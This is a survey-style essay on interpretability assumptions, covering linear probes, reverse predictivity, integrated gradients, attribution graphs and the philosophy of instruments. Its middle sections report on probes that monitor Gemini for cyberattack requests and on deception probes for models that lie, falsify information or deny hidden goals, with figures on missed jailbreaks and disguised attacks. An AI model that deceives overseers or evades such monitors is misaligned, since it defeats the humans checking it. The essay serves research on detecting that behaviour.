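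Even the claim that a model uses information can mean several things. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, removing five heads from Qwen damaged its answers to clock-time problems, the heads' activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring one head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results don't establish that this head represents the operation. When Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both problems used the same operation. The activation seems to have carried something general about the prompt. Quirke ran the full set of controls for only about 8 of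 15 combinations of model and problem type, and does not rule out a portable representation elsewhere.

### Linear readability without learning

A good linear probe score may not show that the network learned anything about the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use a classical result about random features to explain why in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A random feature is a fixed function of the input with randomly chosen parameters, such as a cosine wave with a random frequency and starting point. A layer of an untrained network is roughly a collection of such features.

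If a property z varies smoothly enough with the input, one can write it as a weighted average over every random feature that might have been drawn:

z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ(x, ω)]

Here ψ(x, ω) is the feature with parameters ω, and β(ω) is its weight. A network with d features has a random sample of them, and a weighted average over the sample approximates the average over all of them. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest size a feature can reach and R measures how complicated the property is. A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of features, so it can compute the sample average. With enough features, it can therefore read almost any smooth property from an untrained network.

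Kutluozen and colleagues checked this in a simulation. They drew points from a square, passed the two coordinates through 256 fixed random waves, and fed the result to a small neural network. They then trained linear probes to recover the coordinates. For an untrained network, the probes' R² rose with network width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. At that width and above, the probes could not distinguish an untrained network from one trained to report the coordinates.

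Heap and colleagues found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, whose latents could be readable in a random network. The same partial remedy applies, which is to run the probe on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results.

### Predicting the activation from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the regression in both directions. An ordinary probe predicts the property from the activation, and they call its R² the *forward* R². *Reverse predictivity* means predicting the activation from the property, and the reverse R² is the share of the activation's total variance that the property explains.

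Suppose a property has variance 1 along one axis of the activation, and the other axes have a total variance of 99 that is unrelated to the property. A probe can read the property's axis and ignore the rest, so the forward R² is 1. The property accounts for only 1 of the 100 units of variance, so the reverse R² is 0.01. The network represents the property perfectly, but in a very small part of its activation.

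A low reverse R² is hard to interpret alone, because a single property can't account for more variance than the activation has along the direction where it varies most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide reverse R² by the highest value it could reach. For r independent properties, this ceiling is the share of variance in the r directions where the activation varies most. In the example, if the 99 unrelated units of variance lie along a single axis, the ceiling is 0.99 and reverse R² is about 1% of it. If they are spread over 99 axes with variance 1 each, the ceiling is 0.01 and reverse R² equals it, because the property accounts for as much variance as any other direction.

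*Spectral concentration* locates the property's share by rescaling the r largest directions to equal variance and measuring how much of each is a linear function of the properties. The *out-of-distribution* test trains the probe under one condition and tests it under another. In the simulation, the probe was trained on points near the center of the square and tested on points farther out.

The reverse R² of the untrained network stayed near 0.2 at every width. A network trained with a penalty on large weights reached 0.99, and one trained without the penalty reached 0.78, although probes read the coordinates perfectly from both. Kutluozen and colleagues think the penalty matters because reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so training with it moves the property to a direction with more variance. The other two tests distinguished trained from untrained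 networks less clearly. At a width of 1,024, the untrained network's spectral concentration had risen to 0.71, and its probes extrapolated almost as well as those of the trained networks.

### Six vision transformers

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 random scenes of four people and two animals, once in an underwater style and once in a Western style. They probed for the 12 coordinates that give the positions of these six figures. The six models had learned from unlabeled images (DINOv2 and DINOv3), labeled images (DeiT), or images with captions (CLIP). Each cell gives the value for the trained model, then the value for an untrained copy. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions for a probe trained on one style and tested on the other.

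| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
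| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training raises the reverse R² about sevenfold or more. It also improves the forward R² at these sizes, so these networks are still some way from the limit in which any network, trained or not, would do. But the positions account for only about a quarter to two-fifths of the variance they could. In larger DINOv3 models, probes read the positions better, but the positions account for less of the variance, which forward scores alone don't show.

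The diagnostics can also fail, since a high reverse R² doesn't show that a network has learned anything. On some simpler benchmarks, untrained networks had a higher reverse R² than trained ones. Raw pixels can score 0.84 on pictures of a single shape on a plain background, because position, size and color account for most of what varies.

The diagnostics are also linear, so a property can score low even when it is well represented. Suppose an activation consists only of the time of day, placed evenly around a circle. Time determines the activation completely. But if time is written as a number from 0 to 24, a linear prediction explains only 30% of the activation's variance, which gives a reverse R² of 0.30. If time is written as a pair of coordinates on the circle, the reverse R² is 1. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful curved encoding scores low. In two of their six comparisons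 on the simpler benchmarks, the choice of how to write the properties changed whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher.

Kutluozen and colleagues' standard is also stricter than the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is a sum of thousands of features, each one can account for only a small part of the variance, so the hypothesis predicts a low reverse R² for any single feature. Low scores are evidence against the view that a probed direction is one of the main axes along which a network organizes its inputs. They expect directions that fail their tests to also be less reliable for changing a model's behavior in unfamiliar conditions, but they haven't tested this.

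### A probe used as an alarm

An auditor who only wants an alarm may not need to know what the probe's direction represents. She can set a threshold and count how often the probe is right on labeled cases it has not seen. She then assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases closely enough for the measured error rates to hold.

Google DeepMind uses probes in this way to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on data chosen to differ from the training data. Their simplest probe averages a linear score over all the tokens in a prompt. The probe they selected passes each activation through a small neural network, averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. The table compares both probes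 with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the requests.

| Error | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
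| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaged probe works tolerably on short prompts but misses nearly every attack in long ones. The failure comes from the assumption that evidence should be averaged across tokens, and has little to do with the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose 500 tokens of an attack score +4 each in a prompt where the other 899,500 tokens score −1. The average is −0.997, almost the same as it would be without the attack. A version that took the maximum of a running average of linear scores missed only 1.73% of attacks in long prompts, but it raised false alarms on 13.55% of long ordinary prompts.

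False alarms matter a great deal because attacks are rare. If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million short prompts would contain 100 attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds that counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack. When they passed uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model, the error was lower than with either method alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. The work informed probes that now run in Gemini.

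This process did not require the selected probe to be linear. Kramár and colleagues kept whatever worked on the test data, so if the linear representation hypothesis had been false, they would have lost some accuracy at most.

### What a deception probe has learned to detect

Deception is harder to monitor because its labels are less certain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained to detect whether a statement is true, using only cases where the model answered honestly. On deceptive cases, their AUROC was close to 0. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. A likely explanation is that "this is true" and "the model will say this" have the same labels when the model is honest, so the probe can learn either one, but they have opposite labels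 when the model lies. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases reached an AUROC of 1.000, so a linear direction for truth did exist, but the honest cases alone had not identified it.

Other results suggest that the choice of examples matters more than the form of the probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that linear deception probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became fragile when the text changed. Adding varied writing styles to the training data restored their AUROC to about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the differences in their performance to the design of the system prompt. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032. Using a separate probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but those probes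 were chosen after seeing the results.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a linear probe for falsified information with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified cases when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

In the largest effort so far, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether the model makes a statement it believes to be false. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once. They chose it partly because it assumes little about how concepts are represented. On one set of simulated tasks where an agent might pursue a hidden goal, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read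 only the agent's actions.

They also compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one was lying, but the visible transcripts had the same structure. The probe detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is an advance, since an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting.

The probe depends on an assumption about what models believe. Most of its training labels come from statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. For hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if it had to learn that fact to do well in training. This theory of belief is reasonable, but a good score can't confirm it, because the test labels are based on the same theory. Hollinsworth and colleagues also exclude statements that are true but misleading.

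If the model told one lie of the kind in the hidden-goal test, the probe would have about a 6% chance of missing it. The auditor has no such estimate for an answer that is true but misleading, or for a lie unlike any of the test cases.

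## What attribution methods assume

Suppose the auditor finds a false answer in a transcript and wants to know what produced it. A probe could show whether the activations resemble those behind other lies, but not which words in the prompt or parts of the network led to the answer. Attribution methods address this by scoring how much each input or component contributed.

Attribution methods assume that an output can be divided into separate shares, and that there is a sensible alternative to compare the actual input with. In their basic form, they need neither of the two hypotheses, because they don't depend on how the network stores a concept. They take on the assumptions of sparse autoencoders only when researchers use a learned dictionary to decide what counts as a component.

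### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. In a linear model, multiplying each input by its gradient gives that input's exact contribution to the output. For example, if f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (1, 4), the products are 3 and 8, which add up to the output of 11.

Using the gradient at an input to measure a feature's importance can fail when the network's output flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

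Their solution, called *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a *baseline* x′ that stands for the absence of information. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Using 20 to 300 evenly spaced steps usually approximates the integral to within 5%. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 is 1, so x gets credit for the whole output.

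The simplest function whose inputs work together is f = x₁x₂, which equals 1 at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs equal α along the path. The gradient for each input is the current value of the other, which averages 0.5, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ stays at 1 and gets an attribution of 0, while the gradient for x₂ is 1 throughout, so x₂ gets an attribution of 1.

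| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the product x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1, the gradient times input scores add up to 2, but the output is 1. They overshoot because each gradient includes the full effect of changing one input while the other stays at 1. Setting either input or both to 0 lowers the output by 1, so no set of scores can add up to the output and also give the effect of removing each input. Giving each input 0.5 is a convention for reporting their joint effect, and someone who took 0.5 to be the loss from removing x₁ would underestimate that loss by half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions between inputs.

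### Axioms and baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms because they found attributions hard to test directly. If a researcher deletes the highest-scoring pixels and the network's confidence falls, the scores may be right, or the confidence may have fallen because the network wasn't trained on pictures damaged in this way.

The *sensitivity* axiom requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature gets a nonzero score. *Implementation invariance* requires equal scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, however they compute it. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. A feature that never affects the output must get a score of zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two networks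 must be the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

A method can follow any smooth path from the baseline to the input and still satisfy these axioms. For x₁x₂, a path from (0, 0) that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives all the credit to x₂. The straight path is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Another method, based on Shapley and Shubik's work in economics, averages over several paths, one for each order in which the inputs could change. It agrees with integrated gradients on x₁x₂, but not on the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the average over orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

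Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that each of four sets of axioms singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. A user can learn from these results which formula follows from the axioms, but she still has to judge whether the axioms suit her question and choose a baseline.

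For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline. The formula then gives zero to every pixel that is black in the input, because its value is the same in both images. A network might recognize a panda partly by its black patches, but those patches would get no credit. An image of random noise also contains no object, but using it as the baseline would give different scores.

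Integrated gradients measures how much each word contributes to a model's output, compared with a baseline input meant to carry no information. For text, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a baseline in which every word's vector is zero. They admit that this isn't a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, changed the model instead. They trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to fill in masked tokens, so it has learned how to treat a position with no information. This should make a baseline of masked tokens less artificial, but the user still has to decide how to divide the credit when two tokens matter only together.

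Scores can be useful even if they depend on such choices. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network for chemistry, several atoms in a molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbors. This led them to a flaw in the network's design, which they confirmed by examining the architecture.

### Tests with randomized networks

For images, researchers often display attribution scores as a *saliency map*, a picture in which the pixels with the highest scores stand out. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, block by block from the output to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only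 memorize.

Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave maps that barely changed even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

For integrated gradients, randomizing the top layers removed almost all correlation between the new scores and the originals. Without the scores' signs, however, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks were randomized. A linear model shows why. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives pixel i a score of wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is its weight. Random weights scramble the signs, but the score is still zero wherever the picture is black, so the picture's outline remains visible.

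Failing such a test is a good reason not to use a method to debug a network, because the method's output hardly depends on the network. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Whether a method fails may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a later study, used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. It reports that plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version, highlighting the relevant object and giving visibly different maps for a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, there may be little besides the bird for a method to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

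### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can't guarantee a correct answer.

The difficulty arises even with one input. Suppose its baseline is 0 and its value is 1. Completeness requires its score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. One model might compute f(x) = x. Another's output might rise from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then fall steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. The input gets a score of 1 in both models, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

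Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of inputs and to every method that is complete and linear. A method is *linear* if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages over orders. For any two ways a model might behave near the input, there is a model that behaves the first way and another that behaves the second way, and both get the same score. So no test based on the score is guaranteed to detect one behavior more often than it raises false alarms on the other.

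The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighborhood of interest, and that the class of models is flexible enough to include many piecewise linear functions. Both conditions usually hold for neural networks. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. A plain gradient can still predict the effect of a sufficiently small change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

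The theorem concerns the worst case in a class of models, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless for networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

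These results are strong evidence against using a complete and linear score to predict the effect of a small change. They don't contradict the score's literal meaning, which is a share of the difference between the input and the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then simply changing the input many times and recording the outputs.

### Estimating changes inside a network

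Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same input scores, even if they compute it in different ways. To learn how a network reached an answer, a researcher has to score its internal components, such as attention heads.

The direct method is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain that this expense motivated *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect:

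Δf ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇ₐf

Here, a is the component's activation in the original run, a′ is its activation in the other run, and ∇ₐf is the gradient of the output with respect to a in the original run. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the components. The second prompt now acts as the baseline, so the scores depend on which prompt the researcher chooses.

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two activations. For f = x₁x₂, both gradients at (1, 1) are 1, so the predicted change from moving to (0, 0) is −1 − 1 = −2, while the true change is −1. The estimate leaves out the product of the two changes, (−1) × (−1) = 1. It is exact if only one input changes, but a single component in a transformer can affect both factors of a product, for instance by changing both which positions an attention head attends to and what it copies from them.

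For small changes, the error is small. If both inputs fall from 1 to 0.9, the predicted change is −0.2 and the true change is −0.19. If both fall by t, the error is t². But swapping in an activation from a different prompt may not be a small change. The estimate can also miss an effect entirely. In the flat example, moving x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the predicted change is 0.

One correction is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations, which is integrated gradients applied to a component. For the product, the gradient at the halfway point, (0.5, 0.5), gives the correct change of −1 on its own. Other functions need more points, and each point takes another pass through the network. A researcher can also run real interventions on the components with the highest estimates. This exposes overestimates but misses any component whose effect was wrongly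 estimated as zero.

The result of even an exact intervention depends on what replaces the original activation. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that common measures of whether a set of components explains a behavior were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers removed the other components.

### Building an attribution graph

A large component such as an attention head may do many unrelated things, so its score may not explain what it contributed to a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a sparse dictionary to get smaller components with recognizable meanings. Their method traces an answer through an *attribution graph*, a diagram whose arrows show how strongly parts of the prompt and the network affect one another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes code that others can use to build these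 graphs.

The method begins with the feed-forward layers, the nonlinear blocks that process each token separately. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a *transcoder* uses sparse latents to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The transcoder can then replace the layer, so a researcher can follow one latent's effect on another without tracing it through the original neurons.

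Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E_ℓ contains the weights for reading it, and a_ℓ lists the latents' strengths. The matrix Dₖ→ℓ contains the directions that latents from layer k add at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the feed-forward layer. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimizes the squared error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token.

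Replacing all of a model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so 50% isn't the match rate for ordinary text.

For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then build a *local* replacement model that gives exactly the same output as the original. They add back the transcoder's errors as fixed quantities called *error nodes*. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the factors the network uses to normalize its activations. Adding back the errors guarantees that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

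With these parts frozen, every active latent's effect on the next is linear. The value of the arrow from one latent to another is the source latent's strength times a fixed weight, and a latent's score before its threshold is the sum of its incoming arrows. Suppose a latent receives 0.8 from one source, −0.3 from another and 0.2 from an error node. Its score is 0.7, so it is active if its threshold is 0.5. Removing the 0.8 source would lower the score to −0.1 and switch the latent off. Its strength would fall by 0.7, not 0.8, because the threshold is still nonlinear.

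A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behavior explained by the graph by 20%. In one example, the model was given the first letter, N, of the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and had to complete it. The remaining graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for their initials, and from there to the answer, "DAG".

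### Assumptions from the dictionary and from the linearization

An attribution graph combines the assumptions of a sparse dictionary with those of treating the rest of the network as linear.

| Assumption | Source | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs are sparse sums of fixed directions | Dictionary | Error nodes hold much of the explanation |
| The latents' labels describe what the latents represent | Dictionary | Arrows connect wrongly named nodes |
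| Only active latents matter | Dictionary | The graph omits latents that the network suppressed |
| The transcoder uses the same mechanism as the layers it replaces | Dictionary | The model responds differently to interventions |
| The attention patterns need no explanation | Linearization | The graph omits why the model looked at a token |
| Normalization stays fixed | Linearization | Predicted effects may have the wrong size |

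Either set of assumptions can fail without the other. A perfect transcoder would leave no error nodes, but the graph still wouldn't explain the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues note that one could also build the same kind of graph from ordinary neurons, which would keep the linearization but drop the learned dictionary.

An earlier method avoided approximating the effects between nodes. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes inserting two modules into GPT-2 Small so that the paths through its feed-forward layers and the information moved by attention are strictly linear. The effects are exact for the modified model, but whether they hold for the original depends on how faithfully the modules reproduce it.

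### Frozen attention

An attention head multiplies the information at an earlier token (x₂) by the weight it gives that token (x₁), as in f = x₁x₂. Freezing x₁ at 1 turns the function into f = x₂, so x₂ gets all the credit, as it does with a baseline of (1, 0). The arithmetic is correct, but this attribution can't explain why the weight was 1.

For some prompts, the interesting part is why the model attends to a particular token, which the attribution graph doesn't explain. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model correctly predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out that the model attended to that token because it came after "Aunt". In another example, the model correctly picks 1945 from three options for the year World War II ended. The graph traces its answer, "B", mainly to a latent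 for tokens following "(B)", and doesn't show how the model identified the correct date.

An attention score depends on a product of information from two tokens, so one can assign it to pairs of latents, one from each token, without a new theory of how networks represent concepts. For x₁x₂, the pair gets the full credit of 1 instead of dividing it between x₁ and x₂. The difficulty is the number of pairs, since 100 active latents at each of two tokens make 10,000. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) has since used interactions between features to add explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs.

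### Error nodes and tests of the graphs

Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can't trace it any further. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how often this happens. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than errors.

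In one example graph, the replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence began at error nodes. The completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score for the same prompt was 0.37 and the completeness score was 0.78. These figures come from a single prompt, and error nodes can account for a much larger share on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the graph couldn't show how it had recognized the request. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

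A less visible gap is that a standard graph displays only active latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and that recognizing a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model invents an answer may require knowing why these latents were off. The researchers identified these latents by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

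The replacement model may compute its answer differently from the original even when its errors are small. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph from single-layer transcoders had a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these repeated steps into latents at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it shows the wrong mechanism if the original model reinforces the answer over several layers.

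Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by intervening on the original model. When they removed one latent and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Predictions of an effect's size became especially unreliable, which they suspect was partly due to frozen normalization.

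Case studies of attribution graphs usually confirmed the expected direction of an effect, but the tests were coarse. They often changed several related latents at once, and they tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect. The results support using the graphs to find hypotheses about a particular answer, especially over short chains of latents. If an auditor traces a false answer to one latent, she can suppress that latent in the original model and check whether the answer changes. If she finds no latent related to deception, the cause of the false answer may still lie in an error node, an attention pattern or a latent that the network had switched off.

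## Whether using a tool commits its user to the theory

People who use these tools may object that they don't hold the theories behind them. An engineer can steer a model with a vector because it works, and have no opinion about how networks store concepts. Philosophers of science have long debated whether people can use an instrument without accepting its underlying theory. Based on their arguments, the objection seems to hold for only some conclusions.

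### Observation and theory

Philosophers call an observation *theory-laden* if what someone sees, or what the result means, depends on a theory. The idea goes back at least to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking recounts Duhem's argument that scientists never have to give up a theory. For example, if a star is not where the theory predicts, they can blame the telescope.

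In 1958, Norwood Russell Hanson claimed that seeing is theory-laden. Thomas Kuhn supported a similar view in 1962 with an experiment on playing cards. People who briefly saw a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one, and noticed something was wrong only after repeated exposures. Kuhn inferred that scientists with rival theories see different things when they watch the same experiment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) accepts that such effects occur but argues that scientists can often correct them. Joseph Priestley believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. He taught Antoine Lavoisier to measure the phlogiston in a gas by adding nitric oxide to it over water and noting how far the water level changed. Lavoisier later decided that phlogiston didn't exist and that the test measured oxygen, but he still reported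 the same water levels as Priestley, since both men needed a theory only to interpret them.

This second kind of dependence is harder to avoid. A nurse who reads 38 °C on a thermometer relies on claims about how the thermometer responds to heat. Even if she has never heard of those claims, the reading doesn't support her conclusion about the patient if they are false. In that sense her conclusion commits her to them, just as a conclusion drawn with an interpretability tool commits the user to the tool's working assumptions.

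Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that using a sparse autoencoder commits the user to the theory that features are sparse and linear. Choosing a TopK or JumpReLU design adds the assumption that a feature's activity is seldom both small and important. They cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that, in general, no method can separate the factors behind unlabeled data without some assumption about the data's structure. A researcher therefore can't avoid theory by relying on the data alone.

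This result shows that the tool needs an assumption, but not that its user must believe the assumption is true of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a researcher may choose an assumption because it may fit the data or because it may produce structures people can understand more easily. A researcher who chooses sparse codes because people can read them is making a claim about people. She starts to depend on the linear representation hypothesis when she says the network itself uses the same units.

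Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call explanations *value-laden*, because how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about the model's behavior needs a much more precise one. How much theory a user needs also depends on her purpose.

### What microscopists need to know

Hacking argued that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how diffraction forms a microscope's image, people had the wrong theory of the instrument, yet they rightly believed much of what they saw. Physicists also changed their explanation of the field emission microscope's images from molecular shadows to diffraction, and went on trusting the same pictures.

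Hacking thought that this trust came mostly from practice. One of his examples is the small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. To find out whether the microscope itself produced the dots, researchers put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and then a fluorescence microscope, and the dots appeared in the same places. The two microscopes use unrelated physical processes, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures.

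The grid also tests the microscope. Its makers draw it large in ink and shrink it photographically, so they know which letters a good microscope should show. Biologists can also intervene, for example by injecting fluid into one part of a cell and watching what happens there.

Interpretability has similar checks. Steering a model resembles injecting a cell, and testing a tool on synthetic data with known features resembles using the grid. Most of the sparse autoencoder designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested did poorly on such data.

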